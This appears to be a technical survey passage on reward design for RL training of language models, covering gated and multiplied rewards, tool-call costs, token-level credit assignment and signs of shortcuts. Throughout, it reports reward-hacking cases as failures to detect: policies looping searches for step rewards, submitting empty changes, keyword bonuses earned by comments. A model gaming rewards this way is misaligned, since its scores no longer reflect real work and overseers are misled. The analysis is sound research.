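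Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length AIME responses by at most 1.3 points, under either GRPO or GDPO. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. The averages in the table above follow the same pattern. Lowering the weight doesn't change which attempt earns the higher reward until the weight falls below the accuracy lost by keeping the response short.

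Under GRPO, the weight on length makes no difference in groups where every answer is wrong, as with a small reward for tags. However, this training recipe included dynamic sampling, which may have discarded many such groups.

The team then gated the length reward on correctness, keeping its weight at 1. The results on AIME were:

| Algorithm | Responses that could earn the length reward | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
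|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | All | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Correct only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | All | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Correct only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, gating raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 4.6 points, and more responses ran over the budget. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain is about 1.4 problems, averaged over 16 answers to each. On the other four test sets, gating changed GDPO's accuracy by between -0.4 and +1.9 points. With GRPO, gating raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it slightly on three of the other four sets.

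GDPO's shorter responses may come from the extra credit it gives to rare successes, in this case answers that are both correct and short.

Gating also made it easier to choose how much length to allow by adjusting the reward's weight. Lowering the weight of the gated reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length responses. But the gated models also wrote more, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain in accuracy came from the gate itself rather than the extra room to reason.

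### Multiplication and gating

When correctness is either 0 or 1, multiplication and gating are the same rule. Take a multiplier of $1 + w\,b$:

$$c\,(1 + w\,b) = c + w\,c\,b$$

If the answer is wrong, both sides are 0. If it is correct, both are $1 + w\,b$, which is the gated reward. The two rules differ only when the first component can take values between 0 and 1.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, built a method on multiplication. If $R$ is the score for the task, $\ell$ the length of the response and $\bar{\ell}$ the average length in its group, the new reward is

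$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the value of 0.33 that they used for maths, a response of average length keeps 75% of its score and one half as long keeps 86%. The budget moves with the problem, because long answers are normal in a group that faces a hard one.

They compared this with fixed limits and with an earlier gated penalty on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All the models had trained for 800 steps:

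| Length rule | AIME 2024: accuracy | Average tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit, about 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Fixed limit, about 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplied | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

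The fixed limits hardly affected accuracy on the easier MATH-500 problems but lowered it by 6 to 9 points on AIME. The gated penalty showed the reverse pattern, lowering accuracy on MATH-500 by 27 points even though it never penalised a wrong answer. A gate therefore doesn't prevent a loss of accuracy if the penalty it controls is badly scaled.

The length penalty depends on how many standard deviations a correct response's length is above or below the average. On easy problems, lengths hardly vary, so a few extra tokens can count as an extreme deviation. In one example, the model was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, and it wrote one line of faulty working and gave the wrong answer.

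Easy problems cause trouble for any gated or multiplied length reward under GRPO. If every response in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so even a tiny penalty gives the longer responses a full-sized negative advantage. Li and colleagues discard such groups when they train with the multiplied reward. If the gated baseline kept these groups, they may account for part of its loss on MATH-500.

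#### Rewards between 0 and 1

For chat, the same team took its task reward from a learned model that scores responses on a continuous scale. Multiplication worked well. Training Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO raised its score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled its average response length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the multiplied reward, the model scored 92.8 and averaged 1,178 tokens per response.

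They also tried gating, applying an equivalent length penalty only to responses whose quality exceeded a threshold. Multiplication matched the task reward of ordinary GRPO, but gating fell short of it at every threshold they tried and made responses shorter than they had been before training.

The team blames the jump at the threshold. A gated *penalty* lowers a response's score once its quality passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.25, a response of quality 0.79 earns 0.79 and one of quality 0.81 earns 0.56. A gated *bonus*, like the one for short correct answers, raises the score at the threshold instead, so this comparison isn't evidence against gating in general.

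The size of the effect is also puzzling. The team's main chat runs used an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, which would make the jump only about 0.001. If the comparison used the same value, the jump could matter only in groups with almost identical quality scores.

Multiplying the quality score by a length factor still allows some quality to be traded for brevity. With an $\alpha$ of 0.33, halving an average-length response raises the reward as long as it lowers the quality score by less than about 12%. A response with a quality score of zero still gets no reward, and length affects the reward less for poor responses than for good ones.

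### A multiplied score for tool calls

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, multiplied several parts of correctness together to train an assistant for financial advisers. The full reward has four terms:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{efficiency}} + R_{\text{compliance}}$$

The format term is 1 or 0. The correctness term is a product:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{parameters}}$$

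$S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and 1 otherwise. $S_{\text{coverage}}$ is the share of the required tools that it calls, and $S_{\text{parameters}}$ measures how accurate the parameters are. If a response calls a nonexistent tool but scores 1 on the other two parts, multiplying the three scores gives 0, whereas averaging them equally gives 0.67.

The base model was Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on 4,200 examples and then trained with GRPO. On 500 questions from advisers, the results before a final stage of training on preferences were:

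| Reward | Questions with tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 21% | 82% |
| Four terms, correctness added | 22% | 80% |
| Four terms, correctness multiplied | 15% | 88% |

Multiplying the component rewards reduced tool errors by 7 percentage points compared with adding them. Adding them did no better than a single pass-or-fail reward, so splitting the reward helped only when failing one component could cancel the credit for the others. The evidence comes from a private benchmark with one figure per setting, though 7 percentage points on 500 questions is 35 questions, a fairly large difference.

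Liu attributes the gain to the fact that, when the scores are added, the policy uses accurate parameters to make up for choosing the wrong tool. Multiplying them only partly prevents this, because a tool that exists but is wrong for the task still leaves $S_{\text{name}}$ at 1. The wrong tool does lower the coverage score, but that score reaches 0 only if the response calls none of the required tools.

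#### Does the format gate work as described?

The paper describes the format term as a gate, and says that a response failing it can't receive positive reinforcement whatever its other scores are. But the formula just adds the format term to the others, so a response that omits its written reasoning but makes the right calls in the right number of steps still scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 out of 3. If the group's average is lower than that, GRPO would make the response more likely.

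The published formula is a sum, although the training code may contain a gate that the formula leaves out. A formula that matched the description would multiply the other positive terms by $R_{\text{format}}$. Even then, a response that scored 0 could earn a positive advantage if others in its group scored below 0.

When rewards are summed, a large enough weight on one component can stop high scores on the others from making up for failing it. The compliance term, for example, subtracts 10 for breaking a financial rule, such as promising a return. The other terms are meant to add up to at most 3, so a response that breaks a rule scores at most -7, below every response that doesn't.

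Under GRPO, such a large penalty can give mediocre responses a positive advantage. Suppose that in a group of eight, one response violates the check and scores -7, four score 3 and three score 2. The four best get an advantage of +0.51, and the three that scored 2 still get +0.20 because the violation pulls the group mean below 2.

### Charging for tool calls

A budget can also limit the number of tool calls, which cost time and money. The simplest version subtracts a fee $k$ for each of $n$ calls:

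$$R = c - k\,n$$

The policy then gains from using tools only if they raise its success rate by more than $k\,n$. They may not do so early in training, when the policy uses tools badly. Suppose it answers 20% of questions correctly without tools and 30% with three calls. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, its average reward with tools is 0.30 - 0.15 = 0.15, less than the 0.20 it gets without them. GRPO will then tend to make tool calls rarer, and the policy may never reach the 80% success rate at which tools would clearly increase its reward.

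Applying the tool-call penalty only to correct answers makes the policy less likely to avoid tools. Making three calls then gives an expected reward of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, which is more than guessing gives. But guessing would still give more if tools raised the success rate only from 20% to 22%.

*ToolRLA*'s efficiency term compares the number of steps in the response, $n$, with the number in the best annotated solution, $n^*$:

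$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n - n^*}{n^*}\right)$$

The efficiency score should lie between 0 and 1, but this formula exceeds 1 when a response has too few steps. Suppose a task needs four calls to four tools, and the policy makes only one of them, correctly. It gets 1 for format, 0.25 for correctness and 1.75 for efficiency. The total is 3, the same as for a complete solution, because each omitted call lowers correctness by 0.25 and raises efficiency by 0.25.

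If the code caps the term at 1, the incomplete response earns 2.25 and a complete one still earns 3. Avoidance doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in practice, because removing the efficiency term raised tool errors from 15% to 17% and lowered completion from 88% to 85%. However, missing calls made up 26% of the 200 failures Liu examined in the finished system, so a term that gives full marks for too few steps is worth checking.

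### When small rewards accumulate over many steps

The opposite problem arises when a policy earns a reward for every call. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this on software tasks in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. A model gets a code repository and a bug report. It has up to 15 turns to run commands and edit files, then submits its changes.

The outcome term is 10 if the changes pass the tests, 0 if they fail, -1 if the model submits without changing anything, and -2 if it never submits. Each turn, the model can also earn 0.1 for a valid format, 0.1 for a call that runs, and up to 0.2 for its choice of tool.

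If the algorithm adds all of these without discounting, a model that runs search commands for 15 turns and never submits earns 15 × 0.4 - 2 = 4. A model that submits a failing fix on the fifth turn earns only 2. Submitting ends the episode, so a model that makes an honest but unsuccessful attempt loses the rewards for the remaining turns.

The team's method, Gated Reward Accumulation, gives the step rewards only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold. In the main version, the model must submit a change to the code to reach it, but the change can fail the tests. Under the published formula, a change that fails the tests would also lose the step rewards, but not under the team's description and list of thresholds. A second gate withholds the rewards for the tool call and the choice of tool in any turn with an invalid format.

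The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on examples and then trained it with GRPO. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, averaged over three random seeds:

| Training | Submitted | Submitted a change | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Step rewards added, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Step rewards gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
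| Step rewards gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

When the rewards were added together, the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, and the model repeated search commands until it ran out of turns. Gating prevented this collapse and submissions rose sharply, but after 75 steps, 71% of attempts ended in a submission with no change to the code, up from 28%. The policy had mostly learned to score -1 instead of -2, and it fixed no more bugs than at the start.

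### When the gate rarely opens

A gate can remove the early signal that partial credit was supposed to supply. Suppose half of all responses are short, but only 2% are correct, and half of the correct ones are short. An ungated length reward varies within 99% of groups of eight responses. If the reward is gated on correctness, only 1% of responses receive it, so it varies within only 8% of groups. This is usually harmless for a length reward, because brevity isn't useful until the policy can solve the task, but it matters when the gated component was meant to help the policy reach its first success.

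Sun and colleagues tested this by changing what the policy had to achieve before it could earn step rewards. Without the outcome gate, the rates of submissions and code changes fell to zero after 75 steps. When they gave step rewards only if the policy fixed the bug, it almost never qualified, and both rates rose more slowly than with a gate that required only a submission. The best gate was one the policy could already pass in a good share of its attempts.

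In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) found a case where a strict gate worked much better than a lenient one. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write programs that choose items from a list, where some items require others and some can't go together. Format makes up 0.1 of the reward, execution 0.2, and the value of the chosen items 0.7. The value counts only if the selection breaks no constraints.

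In the lenient version, each broken constraint subtracted a fixed amount from the value. Over three training runs, the programs produced valid selections 57.4% of the time with this penalty and 97.8% with the strict gate. Ignoring a constraint can often raise a selection's value, and under the lenient reward that gain could exceed the penalty. The result depends on the size of the penalty, since a large enough one would be equivalent to the gate.

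The policy could already pass this gate fairly often. In a separate check of training, 86% of the groups of 64 programs contained at least one valid selection, and the average number of valid selections rose from 23 early on to 51 later. The execution term also applied outside the gate, with a bonus for a valid selection and a penalty that grew with the number of violations. Programs that broke fewer constraints could therefore score higher even in a group with no valid program.

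### Weights that change during training

A schedule can reward an easy component while the policy needs it and then reduce that reward. Massoudi and colleagues did this in their execution term. A program received a bonus of 0.2 if its code contained words such as "graph", "neighbor" or "backtrack", which suggest a suitable method. After 40% of training, the bonus fell to 0.04.

A program could earn this bonus by mentioning a graph in a comment, which is a good reason to fade it. But none of the team's variants kept the bonus constant, so the effect of fading it is unknown. Removing both the bonus and a penalty for naive sorting lowered the share of valid selections from 97.8% to 74.8%, with large differences between runs.

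Fading a bonus also has less effect under GRPO than the reduction in weight would imply, because a bonus of 0.04 counts as much as one of 0.2 in groups where nothing else differs. Only a weight of zero removes the effect completely. By then the policy may be hard to change if partial credit has already made a middling answer very likely, as in the theorem Shang and colleagues proved.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, let the results on a separate development set decide when to withdraw a reward. Their reward is

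$$R = R_{\text{main}} + \sum_i \alpha_i(t)\,R_i$$

where each $\alpha_i(t)$ is 0 or 1 and only one is 1 at a time. The main reward measures the quality of the final answer and stays on throughout. Six auxiliary rewards take turns, starting with answer tags and ending with whether the cited law supports the conclusion. When the best development score has barely improved over four evaluations, the method switches off the current auxiliary reward, returns to the best saved version of the model, and switches on the next.

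They trained Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on legal cases, and measured its average score on a benchmark of Chinese judgments:

| Training after fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Main reward only | 0.7684 |
| All rewards at once | 0.7671 |
| One auxiliary reward at a time, no return to earlier versions | 0.7718 |
| Full method | 0.7786 |

Adding all six auxiliary rewards at once was no better than using the main reward alone. Using them in turn scored about half a point higher than using them all at once, and returning to the best saved version gained a little more. These differences are small for single scores. Returning to saved versions could also help without any auxiliary rewards, because it keeps the model that did best on the development set. The comparison doesn't include a run with only the main reward and the same selection of saved versions, which would show how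 much the schedule itself contributed.

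## Can each component's credit be sent to the tokens that earned it?

GRPO and GDPO both give every token in a response the same advantage. If a tool call has the right arguments but lacks the required reasoning tags, the penalty for the missing tags also makes those arguments less likely. A query can also read the wrong column and still run, and the credit for running can make the wrong column more likely. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes the same problem for a single reward, where filler gets as much credit as a pivotal deduction.

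These errors tend to cancel over many rollouts, because the policy gradient is correct on average even when all tokens share one advantage. They still add noise, which slows learning. Moving credit to selected tokens can reduce the noise, but the update then no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. If a method keeps selecting the wrong tokens, more rollouts won't correct the resulting bias.

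TRUST-SQL gave some evidence that placement matters, since its schema reward helped only when it applied to the part of the rollout it concerned.

### When each component has its own stretch of text

Credit is easiest to place when the designer knows in advance which text each component depends on. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve a maths problem and then state their confidence as a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward for confidence is $-(q-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage for correctness applies only to the solution's tokens, and the advantage for confidence applies only to the tokens that state the confidence.

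The second block needs a different baseline, because its reward depends on whether the solution before it was correct. Take an invented group of four responses:

| Solution | Confidence | Reward for confidence | Advantage over group mean | Advantage over same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | -0.01 | +0.28 | +0.04 |
| Correct | 0.7 | -0.09 | +0.20 | -0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | -0.25 | +0.04 | +0.28 |
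| Wrong | 0.9 | -0.81 | -0.52 | -0.28 |

Both reports that follow a correct solution score above the group mean, mostly because the solutions were correct. The last column compares each report only with others that followed the same outcome, so it measures the report itself.

On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 67.9% accuracy with the second baseline and 66.4% with the group mean. RLCR, an earlier method that adds the two rewards together, reached 68.7%, but its stated confidence was further from its actual accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the blockwise method, which credits each reward separately, was about as accurate as RLCR (75.1% and 75.0%).

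The separation helped more when Pavlenko and colleagues replaced the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, which grows very large for confident mistakes. When the rewards were summed, the model often learned to report extremely low confidence and refuse to answer. With separate blocks, the penalty applied only to the confidence report, and the 7-billion-parameter base model reached 76.7% after 1,024 training steps.

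A database query has no such boundaries. The table, column and filter value appear side by side, and any of them can cause a wrong result.

### Replaying a response to find the relevant tokens

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, propose a way to find the tokens without marked boundaries. Their method, MRTPO, starts with GDPO's separately normalised advantages. It then uses the information behind each check, which for a query can be the required layout, the database's error message, or the reference query. For each component $k$, training adds these steps:

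1. Append the information for all the components to the prompt, and feed the finished response through the policy again. Record the probabilities of every possible next token at each position $t$. The policy generates nothing new.
2. Remove only the information for component $k$ and repeat.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at each position.
4. Move the advantage for component $k$ towards the positions where they differ most.

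Both prompts keep the information for the other components, so the comparison doesn't pick up the general effect of adding text to a bare prompt. The distance is

$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}\left(p_t^{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_t^{\setminus k}\right)}{\ln 2}}$$

where $p_t^{\text{all}}$ and $p_t^{\setminus k}$ are the two sets of probabilities and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Each token's weight for component $k$ is then

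$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar{q}_k}$$

where $\bar{q}_k$ is the average distance over the response. The weights average 1, so the response keeps its average advantage for each component. The main experiments use $\beta = 0.5$, which leaves every token at least half of its uniform share.

#### An example with invented distances

The earlier query counts female students by looking for 'Female', although the column stores 'F', so it runs but gives the wrong result. Suppose a correctly formatted response with this query is in a group of eight, where seven responses have the right format, six contain a query that runs, and three get the right result. Its advantages are then +0.38 for format, +0.58 for running and -0.77 for the result. GDPO gives every token the sum, +0.18, so the update makes 'Female' more likely.

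The distances in the next table are invented, and each part of the response counts as one token. Both advantage columns leave out the final rescaling across the batch.

| Part of the response | Distance: format | Distance: running | Distance: result | GDPO advantage | MRTPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.66 |
| SELECT COUNT(\*) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | +0.18 | +0.35 |
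| FROM students | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| WHERE gender = | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| 'Female' | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | +0.18 | -0.81 |

The average distance is 0.2 for each component. 'Female' therefore has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7/0.2 = 2.25 for the result component, which turns the penalty of -0.77 into -1.74. The other two components add +0.93, so the advantage for 'Female' is -0.81. The five advantages still average +0.18, but the update now makes the wrong value less likely and the rest of the query more likely.

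Two safeguards weaken the effect. The method raises $\beta$ gradually from 0 over the first ten training steps, and it shrinks all the shifts in a batch if they are larger overall than the uniform advantages. If the batch contained only this response, 'Female' would end up at about -0.17.

### Results on queries, instructions and tools

For text-to-SQL, Zhai and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models for 100 steps on Spider, with pass-or-fail components for format, running and the right result. The table shows averages over three training runs:

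| Model and test | No training | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, average of six test sets | 53.88% | 65.37% | 67.32% | 68.60% |
| 7B, average of six test sets | 69.28% | 70.93% | 71.55% | 73.15% |
| 3B, BIRD only | 36.88% | 43.54% | 47.13% | 46.26% |
| 7B, BIRD only | 51.63% | 54.00% | 55.11% | 56.42% |

MRTPO's lead in average score is better supported for the 7-billion-parameter model, where it is 1.6 points and each method's average had a standard deviation below 0.3 between runs. For the smaller model, the lead of 1.3 points is within GDPO's standard deviation of 1.7. Variation between runs could also explain GDPO's better score on BIRD.

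Two ablations on the larger model test whether it matters which tokens receive the credit. When the team kept the token weights but shuffled their positions within each response, the average fell to 71.03%, slightly below GDPO. When they replayed all the components together and used one set of weights for the summed advantage, the model scored 72.56%. Finding important tokens in general therefore accounted for about 1.0 point of the 1.6-point gain over GDPO, and matching each component to its own tokens added the other 0.6.

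The instruction-following experiments had more components: each prompt contained five to thirteen constraints, and the program scored each one separately. On IFBench, whose constraints don't appear in training, MRTPO beat GDPO by 2.4 points with Qwen3-4B and 3.2 with Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over all the instruction tests, the gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points, smaller than on SQL, so these averages don't support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that the method helps more when there are more components. On one test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.8 points lower with MRTPO than with GDPO.

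For tool calls, which had only two components, overall accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the right format only a few steps sooner with MRTPO than in the typical GDPO run, reaching a format reward of 0.8 during training after 13 steps rather than 19. The difference looks much larger in tests after ten steps, when the model used the right format in 97% of cases with MRTPO and 2% with GDPO.

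Training steps took only 10% to 20% longer than with GDPO, because a component that doesn't vary within a group has an advantage of zero and needs no replay. The team therefore replayed only 12% to 21% of response-component pairs. The method also needs information that can change the policy's predictions. A length limit provides no such information, so its credit would have to stay uniform across tokens.

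### Does a shifted prediction mean that the token caused the score?

A large shift shows an association between a token and the check: the policy would have predicted differently at that point if given the checker's information. Suppose the reference query uses `COUNT(*)`, and the response uses `COUNT(id)` along with the wrong value `'Female'`. If every student has an id, the two counts are equal. But including the reference could shift the prediction at both places, and the harmless choice would then receive part of the penalty for the wrong result.

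In instruction following, the team could compare the shifts with the text each checker reads. For constraints that Qwen2.5-7B satisfied, 28% of the total distance fell on that text, which made up 10% of the tokens. This is clearly better than chance, but with $\beta = 0.5$ it raises that text's share of the credit only from 10% to about 19%. Some of the remaining credit may be well placed, for instance on earlier words that prepared the required ending, but the comparison can't distinguish those words from irrelevant ones.

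A causal test of a token's credit would change the token and compare the outcomes. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) studies such a test on grade-school maths problems. At a point where the model nearly chose another token, the test samples several continuations after the chosen token and several after the alternative. The token's credit is the difference in success rate. If three of four continuations succeed with the chosen token and one of four with the alternative, the credit is +0.5.

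This test takes a lot of computation. With four continuations on each side, checking every token of a 200-token response would take 1,600 continuations. The test is also noisy. Matteson ran identical requests twice with the same random seeds, and the sign of the credit (positive, negative or zero) differed between the two passes in 9% to 23% of the cases that counted. Restarting from the written text, as published methods do, instead of from the model's saved internal state raised that rate by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of these changes were between zero and a nonzero value. They disappeared when the software performed its arithmetic in the same order regardless of how it grouped the requests.

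Methods that need less compute estimate a token's importance from the model's internal workings. *GRAIL* (2026), which handles a single reward, uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the final answer is to each earlier token. *Self-Distilled RLVR* criticizes methods of this general type for relying on heuristics. MRTPO uses outside information from the checks, but it still relies on how the policy responds to that information.

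### Linking reasoning sentences to output values

*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies responses in which a model reasons in ordinary sentences and then fills in several values. In the main task, the model sees a product's image and description and predicts its packaged weight, its dimensions, and whether it can be folded for shipping. A program scores the three predictions separately.

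The method uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. For each reasoning sentence $j$ and output value $k$, it averages the attention from the value's tokens to the sentence's tokens, written $a_{jk}$. It then computes each value's share:

$$w_{jk} = \frac{a_{jk}}{\sum_{k'} a_{jk'}}$$

To choose the sentence's advantage, the method sorts the shares and finds the largest gap between neighbours. With three components, if that gap is at least 17 percentage points, the method links the sentence to the components above the gap whose share is more than a third. A sentence linked to one component gets that component's advantage. A sentence linked to several gets the average of their advantages, or the advantage of the most strongly linked one if their signs conflict. Sentences without a clear link keep the advantage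 for the whole response. The tokens of each output value get that value's own advantage.

In one training response, the model estimated that a package of earbuds weighed 50 grams and measured 65 by 65 by 35 millimetres. The true figures were 40 grams and 125 by 116 by 24 millimetres. GRPO gave every token an advantage of +1.62. AnchorCredit gave +1.68 to the sentences linked to weight, +0.72 to those linked to foldability, and -0.30 to those linked to dimensions. The sentence that stated the weight had an 85% share for weight, so it was clearly linked to weight. The opening description had shares of 30%, 39% and 31%, too even for a clear link, so it kept the overall advantage.

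Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 6,400 products and tested it on 800. Each error in the table is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values. F1 combines the share of foldable products the model finds with how often it is right when it calls a product foldable.

| Training | Weight error | Dimension error | Foldability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.86% | 22.48% | 89.55% |
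| GRPO with AnchorCredit | 25.12% | 19.68% | 91.31% |
| GDPO | 26.23% | 20.54% | 88.29% |
| GDPO with AnchorCredit | 25.02% | 19.72% | 91.88% |

These figures come from one training run per method. When the team averaged three runs, AnchorCredit's improvement over GRPO in weight error shrank from 5.7 points to 2.3. GDPO alone achieved most of the gain in weight and dimensions, so normalising the components separately may explain much of it.

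An ablation supports sending credit to the reasoning. The weight error was 25.27% when only the reasoning sentences got their own advantages, compared with 30.80%, almost the same as with GRPO, when only the output values did. The detailed rules for choosing components matter less. A simpler version that averaged all the advantages, weighted by attention, had slightly larger errors, but the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

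Results on other tasks varied. In a test of tracking what a user has asked for during a conversation, the share of turns with every detail right rose from 75.3% to 81.3%. On extracting the participants in news events, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. For estimating fat, carbohydrate and protein from a photograph of a meal, the average error fell from 35.0% with GRPO to 33.1% with AnchorCredit, but both averaged 32.7% with a different prompt.

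The team also compared the links with labels from GPT-5.6 Terra for the same sentences. On the untrained model's responses, attention-based links had an F1 of 76.5%, compared with 61.1% for keyword matching, 38.1% for a gradient method and 34.1% for random links. High agreement means that the attention-based links match the sentences another model labeled as relevant to the weight or the dimensions, which is again an association. In the earbuds example, all the sentences linked to dimensions got -0.30, whether the model was choosing the measurements or just listing the three numbers in order.

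Extracting the attention takes an extra pass through the model, and this stage took about 13% of each step's time in one measured stretch of training. Even with this extra time, AnchorCredit did better on products, with a weight error of 26.1% after 19 hours, compared with 30.9% for GRPO after nearly 23 hours.

### Giving each sentence its own score

MRTPO and AnchorCredit both divide up scores for the finished output. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, score the sentences themselves. Their method, CorVer, trains models to answer factual questions from memory. A small language model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and a program counts how often the two occur near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence earns:

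- -0.2 if they never occur together
- -0.1 for 1 to 4 occurrences
- 0 for 5 to 19
- +0.1 for 20 or more

CorVer gives each token its sentence's score plus the scores for the whole response, which include +2 for a correct final answer and -1 for a wrong one. It then normalises these scores within the group, as GRPO does, so two sentences in the same response can have different advantages.

Like other small rewards under GRPO, the sentence scores and any mistakes in them matter most when every answer in the group gets the same outcome reward. The best and worst sentence scores lead to advantages only 0.2 apart if half the answers are correct, but 6 apart if every answer is wrong and the group's standard deviation is 0.05.

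Those mistakes are fairly common. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were true, and 19% of those with a count of at least 20 were false. The count ignores what the sentence claims about the two names. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false, but it gets a high count because the names often appear together.

One ablation kept the sentence scores but averaged them over the whole response, which isolates the effect of placement. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

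| Test set | No sentence scores | Averaged over the response | Applied to each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.61% | 63.53% | 66.19% |
| NQ-Open | 39.81% | 43.88% | 45.48% |
| PopQA | 20.10% | 24.67% | 26.26% |
| SimpleQA | 2.73% | 3.56% | 3.91% |
| TruthfulQA | 40.51% | 41.74% | 46.76% |

Accuracy was highest on all five test sets when each sentence kept its own score. The sentence scores raised mean accuracy by 5.2 points, but by only 2.9 when the team averaged them over each response. More than half of the gain therefore came from the new information about facts, and 2.2 points came from applying each score to its own sentence.

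Averaging the scores lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.7 points, but Fan and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and other small changes had effects of similar size. Raising the penalty for a count of zero from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Checking every subject and object in a sentence and using the lowest count lowered it by 4.9.

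## How can a shortcut be told from progress?

The average of a decomposed reward can rise because the policy solves more problems, or because it collects more partial credit on problems it fails to solve. Under the nested Countdown score, these two invented policies have the same average:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average nested score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Answer tags | 100% | 100% |
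| Evaluates | 100% | 22% |
| Each number once | 100% | 22% |
| Equals the target | 0% | 22% |

Policy A always uses the numbers legally but never reaches the target number. Policy B usually writes a broken expression but solves more than a fifth of the puzzles. The scoring program already computes each check, so logging the results separately takes almost no extra work.

### What separate logs can show

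One warning sign is a partial term that keeps rising while the outcome term stays flat. Policies usually learn the format before the task, so this pattern doesn't prove a shortcut. A falling outcome term is stronger evidence, but it is hard to see when success is rare. If 1% of answers are correct, a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains about 10, give or take 3, so a fall to 0.7% would show up only in an average over many batches.

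A reward that settles at the value of the partial credit is also suspicious. The small Countdown model whose reward stayed at 0.1 on five-number puzzles had learned the format and almost nothing else. But a plateau can end. The tool-calling model's reward stayed level for 250 steps and later rose sharply.

The third sign is a growing share of near-identical outputs. This matters most when the outputs answer different prompts, since correct answers to the same problem often look alike. For example, a program that prints "0" can't be a real solution to every Lua problem. Reading a few dozen outputs is often enough to notice this repetition.

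Verma (2026) gives an example of the first sign in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its reward combined a score for overlap with the reference answer and a score for grounding, which measures whether the answer's words appear in the retrieved passages. It subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed calls.

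The share of held-out questions on which the model's answer exactly matched the reference fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to about 19.9% at step 1,000, although the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was around 88%. Verma concludes that the policy was earning the extra reward terms without answering correctly. The grounding check could have worked as designed, because an answer can use words from a retrieved page and still be wrong.

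The cause is less certain than the pattern. Verma writes that the policy learned to search a lot, but the accompanying table shows about one query per question at step 1,000. Training broke down at step 1,302, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the length limit. Verma takes the second breakdown as evidence that the reward's structure was at fault, but it rules out only the length limit as the cause. In a separate ablation, a model trained on the plain sum got worse without collapsing.

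Many of the project's early scores also came from only about 36 questions per dataset. One such score fell from 66.7% to 55.6% when the test was expanded to 500 questions. If the two held-out averages also came from tests of about 36 questions, the true drop between them could be much smaller or larger than the measured 7 points.

### Checks that pay for too little, and checks that are wrong

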